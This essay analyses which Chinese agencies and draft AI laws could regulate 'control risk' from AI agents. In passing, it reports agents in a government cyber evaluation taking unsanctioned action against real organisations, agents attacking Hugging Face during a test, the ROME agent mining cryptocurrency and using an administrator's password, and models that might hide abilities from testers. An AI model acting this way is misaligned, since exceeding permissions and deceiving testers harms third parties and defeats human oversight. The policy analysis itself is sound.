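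#### The regulator knows content best

The CAC's published enforcement cases don't show that it can reconstruct what an agent did inside a network. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills on 23 July, one week after Moonshot released the model. The CAC may know as much about those skills, but its public registry wouldn't show whether it does.

The CAC has technical expertise as well as censors, however. It has coordinated national cybersecurity work for nearly a decade and has a data and technology support centre, whose staff publicly discuss backdoors and missing safety tests. China's national cyber emergency response centre published the first two versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework jointly with TC260, according to Zhang and colleagues. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards also let developers hire outside assessors.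 The necessary skills therefore exist in and around the CAC, but outsiders cannot tell how many of these specialists review models, or whether the provincial offices that run the first tests have any.

Technical skill doesn't guarantee safe testing either. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents in one of the institute's cyber evaluations took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute had given them open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. If one of the world's most experienced government testers can lose control of a test, the CAC would need to be very careful before asking about thirty provincial offices to run similar ones.

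#### Success means social stability

The last claim is that the CAC's superiors judge it by whether the internet stays calm, and that it will therefore neglect dangers that don't disturb public opinion. The evidence is indirect because the party doesn't publish its criteria for judging the agency. The CAC measures its campaigns by the number of posts and accounts removed, and its rules grade services partly by their influence on opinion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also concludes that the duties serve the state's control of content.

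But the CAC also acts on less visible harms, as its rules on human-like AI show, and companies took those rules very seriously. The rules came out in April and took effect on 15 July 2026. Chen's *Are we human?* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen both moved to disable custom agents before they took effect. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that Tencent had removed a similar feature in June and that users protested over their lost chat histories. If the CAC wrote an equally firm rule on what agents may do without permission, companies would probably respond just as fast, at least for their public products.

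A government that cares about stability also has good reason to fear control risk. An agent that shut down a payment system would cause far more disorder than an unlabelled video. Zhang and colleagues note that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents among the events to monitor and prevent, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. TC260's emergency guidelines sort incidents at generative AI services into four severity levels.

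Pursuing stability may do more damage to the flow of information. Regulators learn a great deal about control risk from other people's accidents, and officials who want calm may prefer that companies report quietly or not at all. The ROME case is some evidence against this, since a team affiliated with one of China's largest technology companies described its agent's misbehaviour in a public paper. But ROME was a research project, and the team had caught the problem itself. A Chinese company whose agents had spent six days attacking another firm would have much more to lose by publishing.

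## Which other agencies could regulate control risk

Control risk often appears before a company has anything to file with the CAC. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and ROME was still in training. A regulator of control risk would therefore need legal power over unreleased models and access to the laboratories and data centres that hold the running copies and logs. It would also need technical staff who can work out what an agent did, and the power to stop a system quickly. It should have little role in promoting the industry, because officials whose careers depend on the growth of AI companies have a reason to accept reassuring reports.

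The table rates seven candidates on these five tests. The ratings are judgements based on each agency's powers and record. The ratings for technical staff are the least certain, since Chinese agencies publish little about whom they employ.

| Agency | Power before release | Technical staff | Access to laboratories and data centres | Power to stop a system | Distance from promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
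| Industry ministry (MIIT) | Partial, through AI ethics review | Strong | Partial, through telecom licences | Partial | Weak |
| Science Ministry | Partial, through research ethics review | Uncertain | Weak outside projects it funds | Weak | Weak |
| Police and state security | Strong on networks and crime, weak on AI itself | Strong on intrusions | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Market regulator (SAMR) | Partial, through certification | Strong on standards, uncertain on agents | Partial | Strong for products on sale | Fair |
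| Planning commission (NDRC) | Weak | Weak | Partial, through project reviews | Weak | Weak |
| Emergency management system | Partial, through planning duties | Weak on AI | Weak before an emergency | Strong during an emergency | Strong |
| CAC with wider powers | Strong, if a law granted it | Fair, but uncertain | Would need new powers | Strong for public services | Fair |

### The industry and science ministries

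The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) can already regulate some AI work before release. It led the 2026 trial measures on AI ethics review, which apply inside laboratories. It also licenses companies that rent out data-centre capacity, though a developer that runs its own computers for its own use doesn't need that licence. Under rules from 2021, makers of network products must report a security flaw to the ministry's platform within two days of learning of it. Adding a similar deadline for reporting agents that escape a sandbox would be a small change. But the current rule covers flaws in products, and an agent's tendency to take passwords may not count as one.

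The ministry's most relevant action so far concerned OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that many Chinese technology companies and local governments adopted in early 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that MIIT warned about it in February through its vulnerability database. OpenClaw ran continuously, made its own decisions and could call on outside resources, so misleading instructions or a bad configuration could lead to unauthorised operations. In March, China's national cyber emergency response centre (CNCERT) added that the agent might misunderstand a user and completely delete emails or core production data. Central regulators restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies.

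So several agencies can respond to a risky agent within weeks, without an AI law. But the restrictions covered state bodies, and officials justified them on data security grounds. Other organisations got advice, including an industry alliance's guidance to monitor agents in real time and shut them down when something went wrong.

MIIT's main weakness is that it also promotes AI. In October 2026, according to Caixin, it counted more than 6,600 AI companies and said a 60-billion-yuan national AI fund had invested in a batch of projects. It has managed a similar conflict with cars. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2025) describes how the rules on autonomous driving grew from local pilot projects into national standards, with strict data protection and public-safety measures. But carmakers need MIIT's approval to sell a car model in China, which gives the ministry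 power over them that it doesn't have over AI developers.

The Science Ministry led AI policy at first but has since lost influence. *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes it as clearly secondary to the CAC by the early 2020s, and a 2023 reorganisation moved its responsibility for high-tech industry to MIIT. The ministry's 2023 measures on science and technology ethics review, issued with nine other bodies, require outside experts to re-examine research on highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. These measures are evidence that the state already claims power over AI research, whether or not anyone plans to release the result. But the ministry's best means of influence is research funding, which matters little to a company that trains models with its own money.

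### The police and the state security organs

The police do well on most of the tests. They protect networks, pursue cybercrime and can seize computers as evidence. Rules the Ministry of Public Security issued in 2018 let officers enter the machine rooms of data centres and internet companies and probe their networks remotely for weaknesses.

They have also punished an AI company that wasn't running a chatbot. Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) describes a case from September 2025, when the ministry's cybersecurity bureau looked into a supplier of training data for generative models. The company had processed face scans and other sensitive biometric data without the required privacy impact assessment. Local police penalised it and ordered it to fix the problem. They used the law on personal information, which applies whether or not the public can use a product. The CAC's AI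 rules apply mainly to public services, so they would have fit this case poorly.

The Ministry of State Security seems to follow frontier AI closely, judging by its minister's article about Anthropic's Mythos. It would probably take over if an AI agent attacked critical infrastructure or obtained state secrets.

Neither body has a rule that defines safe behaviour for an agent. Police usually arrive after something has gone wrong, and the offences they enforce were written for people who mean to do harm. Their involvement could also discourage reporting, because few engineers would speak as freely to a police officer as to an investigator who isn't trying to punish anyone. Zhang and colleagues recommend "blameless" reviews after AI emergencies, which look for the failure without punishing staff, so that staff speak more honestly.

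Officials can also intervene in a laboratory without a published rule. Singer and Sheehan mention reports that authorities in Zhejiang province screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders and told headhunters to stop recruiting the company's staff. Some employees reportedly had to give up their passports. These measures protected valuable secrets, and nothing in the account suggests that anybody checked DeepSeek's agents. But they make a lack of access seem a smaller obstacle than the legal texts imply, because the authorities can get into a laboratory when they care enough about it.

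### Recalls and certificates

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) has the most experience of dealing with unsafe products after they have been sold. In January 2024, Tesla filed a plan with SAMR to recall more than 1.6 million cars in China because drivers could misuse the automatic steering. Tesla fixed most of the cars with a remote software update. A company that hosts an AI agent could likewise update or withdraw it remotely, but a recall would do little about a model that people had already downloaded.

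SAMR also oversees compulsory certification. Companies may not sell products on an official list, or use them in their business, without a certificate. The ban on use is relevant to control risk because it could cover a factory that runs an agent only on its own network, whereas the generative AI measures exempt such a factory.

The list consists mainly of physical goods, however, and a product like a kettle stays the same after it is tested. An agent may get a new model every few weeks, and its owner can give it new permissions in a minute, so SAMR would have to decide which changes cancel the certificate. It would also have to find other tests first, because those in the national standard it issued for generative AI consist of questions and answers. And a model still in training isn't yet a product in any ordinary sense.

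### The planning commission

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) has more influence over AI policy than over any particular AI system. It reviews large investment projects and plans the country's computing infrastructure. It was also one of the three agencies behind the May 2026 opinions on AI agents.

Singer and Sheehan date the rise of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) to the period after ChatGPT, when the economy was weak and Chinese models had fallen behind. The NDRC signed the generative AI measures second, after the CAC. Singer and Sheehan explain that the order of signatures matters in China because it affects budgets and careers. The commission also promoted "consistency evaluations", which require agencies to assess the economic effects of a new rule, including on business confidence. A strict rule on AI agents would have to pass that process.

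The NDRC's own work on AI is largely promotional. On 17 July it released *人工智能合作发展行动计划* (2026), an action plan on international AI cooperation. One of the plan's eight parts covers safety governance and another covers ethics, but most of the others are about data, computing power, open-source software, applications and training. The NDRC would be poorly suited to inspecting laboratories, but it could probably delay or weaken an inspection scheme it opposed.

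### Emergency management and a stronger CAC

China's emergency management system has four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response and rescue, and recovery. The national emergency plan of February 2025 already extends this system to AI, at least on paper. In an emergency, officials could mobilise people and resources from many departments at once.

The Ministry of Emergency Management mostly deals with fires, floods, earthquakes and industrial accidents, and TC260 issued the guidelines for AI emergencies. Warnings about a runaway agent would probably reach the CAC first, because since November 2025 ordinary companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to its provincial offices within four hours.

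This makes the CAC a more plausible candidate than its record on content suggests. It receives incident reports, reviews models before their public launch and has the party rank to get help from ministries. A 2018 reorganisation also moved the national centre that CNCERT belongs to from MIIT to the control of the CAC's party office. Outsiders still can't tell how many of the CAC's staff could examine an agent's logs.

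The CAC would need a law or a State Council regulation to inspect unreleased models, because a departmental rule alone can't expand an agency's powers. The new power wouldn't change the agency's priorities. If a provincial office has two days to test a model, it will probably check the political answers first, since a mistake there could embarrass the whole office. A separate unit with its own budget and tests would help.

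Chinese agencies issue most AI rules jointly, so they are likely to share the regulation of control risk. MIIT could write the tests for laboratories, the police could investigate intrusions and the CAC could keep reviewing public services. Responsibility would be less clear for an internal agent that exceeds its permissions but never leaves the company's network, because the CAC would have no public service to review and the police might have no crime to investigate. Such cases would have to be assigned to a specific agency in advance.

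### Tying developers' safety policies to emergency planning

Zhang and colleagues propose small changes to the present system. Companies already submit documents and pass tests to get a large-model filing. The government would also require a frontier safety policy and a set of tests for catastrophic risks before a company could complete its filing.

In the policy, the developer would name several levels of dangerous capability above what its current model can do, and describe the safety measures it would take if a model reached each one. For example, if a model could copy itself to another computer without help, the developer might keep it on isolated machines. The developer would then test its models at set intervals. Zhang and colleagues suggest the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests as a possible requirement for all new frontier models.

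They link this to emergency planning because its first two phases, preparedness and monitoring, have to be in place before anything happens. They compare the tests to earthquake warning instruments, and the policies to building codes that prevent fires. A developer that has chosen its safety measures in advance doesn't have to invent them in a crisis. People also don't have to agree on how close the danger is, since the measures apply only if a model reaches the threshold. The proposal also has some political backing, since Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should establish technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI.

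In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework that provides a Chinese template for such policies. It sets "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can lead a developer to restrict further work on a model. It has detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in such policies. The policies work best for dangers that people can foresee and measure, and they depend on good tests and honest companies. Government rules may be too rigid, and companies that check themselves may hide problems. The policies also help less in the response and recovery phases.

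Companies haven't reliably kept their voluntary safety promises. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but eight hadn't done so by the end of 2025, including Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three Chinese signatories that Zhang and colleagues name. A Concordia AI survey found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude from this that safety policies should be compulsory, though a compulsory policy can still be vague.

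The requirement has two further problems for control risk. First, it would miss a laboratory that never launched a public service, as the present tests do. It would improve on the present rules for a company that had filed one model, because the company's policy could also cover the successors it was still training. Second, Zhang and colleagues define a catastrophe as something that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Neither ROME nor the agent that wiped a student's work computer caused harm on that scale, but a regulator would learn more from many small failures like these than from waiting for a large one.

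### China's AI safety institutes

In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, but months passed without any sign of a government testing institute like those in Britain and the United States. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, and Singer and Sheehan find its claim of strong government support credible.

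The association's best-documented work is with companies. In July 2025 it convened a session where they updated their voluntary safety commitments, which now include assessing more carefully how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". This addition mainly concerns misuse, and an association has no legal power to enter a laboratory or stop a training run.

Geopolitechs expected in September 2025 that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed that year, would soon overtake it. The new organisation would represent China and its partners abroad, while the CAC kept to its domestic system. An international organisation that has to satisfy its members would be unlikely to inspect Chinese companies. For now, the Shanghai AI Laboratory does the most relevant testing. It can publish its results but can't make developers act on them.

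Diplomacy may force the government to choose an agency. The leaders of China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, ifeng reported. Chinese officials could say little of use through that channel about an accident in a Chinese laboratory unless some agency were responsible for collecting reports of such accidents.

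### What an AI law could change

A national AI law could name a regulator, let it inspect models before release and require companies to keep control of agents they use internally. It could also set penalties far above the usual 100,000 yuan limit on a ministry's own fines. *人工智能立法* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) compares China's AI legislation with the EU's and identifies five problems with China's, including an unclear regulator.

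The law might also do none of this. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (roughly, "put encouraging innovation and supporting development first", 2026) is an interview with two legal scholars. One of them, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed raising algorithm filing and security assessment from departmental rules to a higher legal rank, which would give both more authority. But if the legislature copied them without changes, the public-opinion trigger would remain, and a company's internal agents would still not be covered.

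The other scholar, Dai Xin of Peking University, wanted the law to concentrate on a framework that sets out the values the whole industry must respect. Legal Daily quotes Dai as saying that the law should also make clear who has the power to decide what, and by which procedure. That would be more useful for control risk, which no agency is clearly responsible for now.

Provinces and cities have been writing AI laws while they wait. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), a survey in the state news magazine *Liaowang*, covers drafts in Jiangsu, Guangdong, Hangzhou and several other places. The drafts keep the approach that Shenzhen and Shanghai introduced in 2022, which requires assessment beforehand for high-risk uses and disclosure for the rest. The magazine says recent reports of AI agents behaving in untrustworthy ways during training make it more urgent to keep AI under human control.

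The clauses it offers in response are about explanations. Jiangsu's draft would make providers explain decisions that affect people's rights in fields such as medicine and finance, and Hangzhou's would require an assessment of whether an algorithm is fair and explainable. A patient who loses out because of an algorithm should get an explanation, but requiring one wouldn't have stopped ROME from mining cryptocurrency.

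Hangzhou's draft proposes one thing that the CAC's rules lack, a graded safety assessment for open-source AI (每日商报, *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节*, 2026). This could give somebody a reason to test a model before its developer publishes the weights, although much would depend on the details. *Liaowang*'s interviewees accept that the largest questions, including who is responsible for what an AI system does, need a national law.

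### Three drafts by scholars

Legal scholars have published several full drafts of a national AI law. None has official status, but they are the most detailed public proposals for what such a law might contain.

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, released the first in August 2023. DigiChina published an English version as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The draft would create a National AI Office, so that AI no longer depended on a regulator with another main job. The government would keep a "negative list" of risky AI, and a company would need a permit to develop or provide anything on it. Other systems would need only registration. Because the permit covers development, it could apply to a model still in a laboratory. Its value for control risk would depend on how officials wrote the list. The list might cover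 a general-purpose agent if it included the ability to self-replicate, but not if it named only sensitive industries.

Scholars including Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun followed in March 2024 with a draft that CSET translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. It emphasises liability, specifying when developers, providers and users must answer for misuse, and would allow companies to train models on copyrighted material in most cases. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) describes its oversight as compliance and supervision mechanisms with special attention to "critical AI". Neither CSET's introduction nor AGORA's summary mentions a new agency or a general requirement for a permit before release. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but a court can act only after somebody has suffered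 harm and knows which system caused it.

By then most Chinese legal scholars wanted an AI law soon, according to *人工智能法*, a symposium by Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024). They still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and specific rules.

The newest draft comes from Zhejiang University, which presented it on 24 September 2026. Red Star News' *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) reports that the drafters cut it from 174 articles to 99 over five rounds of revision and visited more than twenty companies. It rests on a theory of "fit" between three things, which the drafters grade separately:

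- a system's capability to act, in four levels, which depend on its autonomy, its permission to use tools, how long it can run and whether it can change its surroundings;
- its cognitive maturity, also in four levels, which depend on accuracy, resistance to errors, limits on behaviour and whether a person can take over;
- the task, in three levels, which depend on how much harm could follow, how many people it would affect and whether anyone could undo it.

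Sun Xiaoxia, who leads the university's institute on digital rule of law, argues that risk comes from a mismatch between these three, not from how powerful a machine is. A system that can act for days but can't recognise when something has gone wrong shouldn't get a task on which lives depend. Each assessment would apply to one version, use and environment, and would have to be repeated when any of them changed. Entry requirements would become stricter as risk increased. The process would run from research to retirement, so it could begin before release.

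This is the best of the three drafts for AI agents, because its criteria include what a system can do and whether a person can stop it. The CAC's rules have no such criteria and grade services by their influence on opinion, among other things. But the theory has a gap on control risk, because it grades the task that people assign, and an agent like ROME does something else. Database maintenance, for example, might count as a low-impact task until the agent uses the administrator's password. Testers could also overrate the maturity of a model that hides its abilities from them. Sun acknowledges that the drafters still have to work out how to test maturity and how large a mismatch must be before it counts.

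Sun's account of the draft doesn't name a regulator, and it's unclear how demanding the checks before release would be. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) reports that the draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch. *中国人工智能立法* (2026), an essay that sets out the same theory, warns against letting "risk anxiety" drive calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation. The drafters seem to want fewer checks overall, with more of them on systems that fit their tasks badly.

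### Who is writing the law?

The State Council announced in its 2023 legislative plan that it would work towards a draft AI law (DigiChina, *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*, 2023), and did so again in 2024. But the government was trying to revive the economy and catch up with American models, and Singer and Sheehan write that it put off a comprehensive law in favour of small changes to existing rules.

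AI legislation came up again in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would speed up its research on the subject that year. On 11 May the State Council called for faster progress on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI in its annual plan. The legislature was more cautious in its own plan, released the same day. It asked "relevant parties" to do the research and drafting, and said it would schedule a review depending on circumstances.

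The NDRC then became the most prominent voice. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, said the commission would speed up the legislative process for the AI law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) adds that Jiang called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, the same three things Xi had asked for in 2025. In a statement on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng went a little further and promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law, alongside separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

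It is not publicly known which body is formally drafting the bill. Neither the legislature's plan nor the reports of the two NDRC statements name one. The NDRC's prominence suggests that it has a large part in the work. Hangzhou's own planning commission drafted that city's AI regulation, but that is weak evidence about who is drafting the national bill. The Ministry of Justice will probably be involved too, because it normally reviews the State Council's bills before they go to the legislature. The CAC has more experience than any other agency, so the drafters are unlikely to ignore it.

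If the NDRC does lead, the law will probably be easier on companies than one that the CAC wrote alone. In November Wang promised transition periods to ease compliance, regular reviews to remove outdated rules, and regulatory sandboxes for particular industries. In a sandbox, companies try new products under official supervision, with more room for mistakes. This could be a good way to observe agents' failures early, if the supervisors know what to look for. The reports don't say which agency would receive the incident disclosures that Wang also wants.
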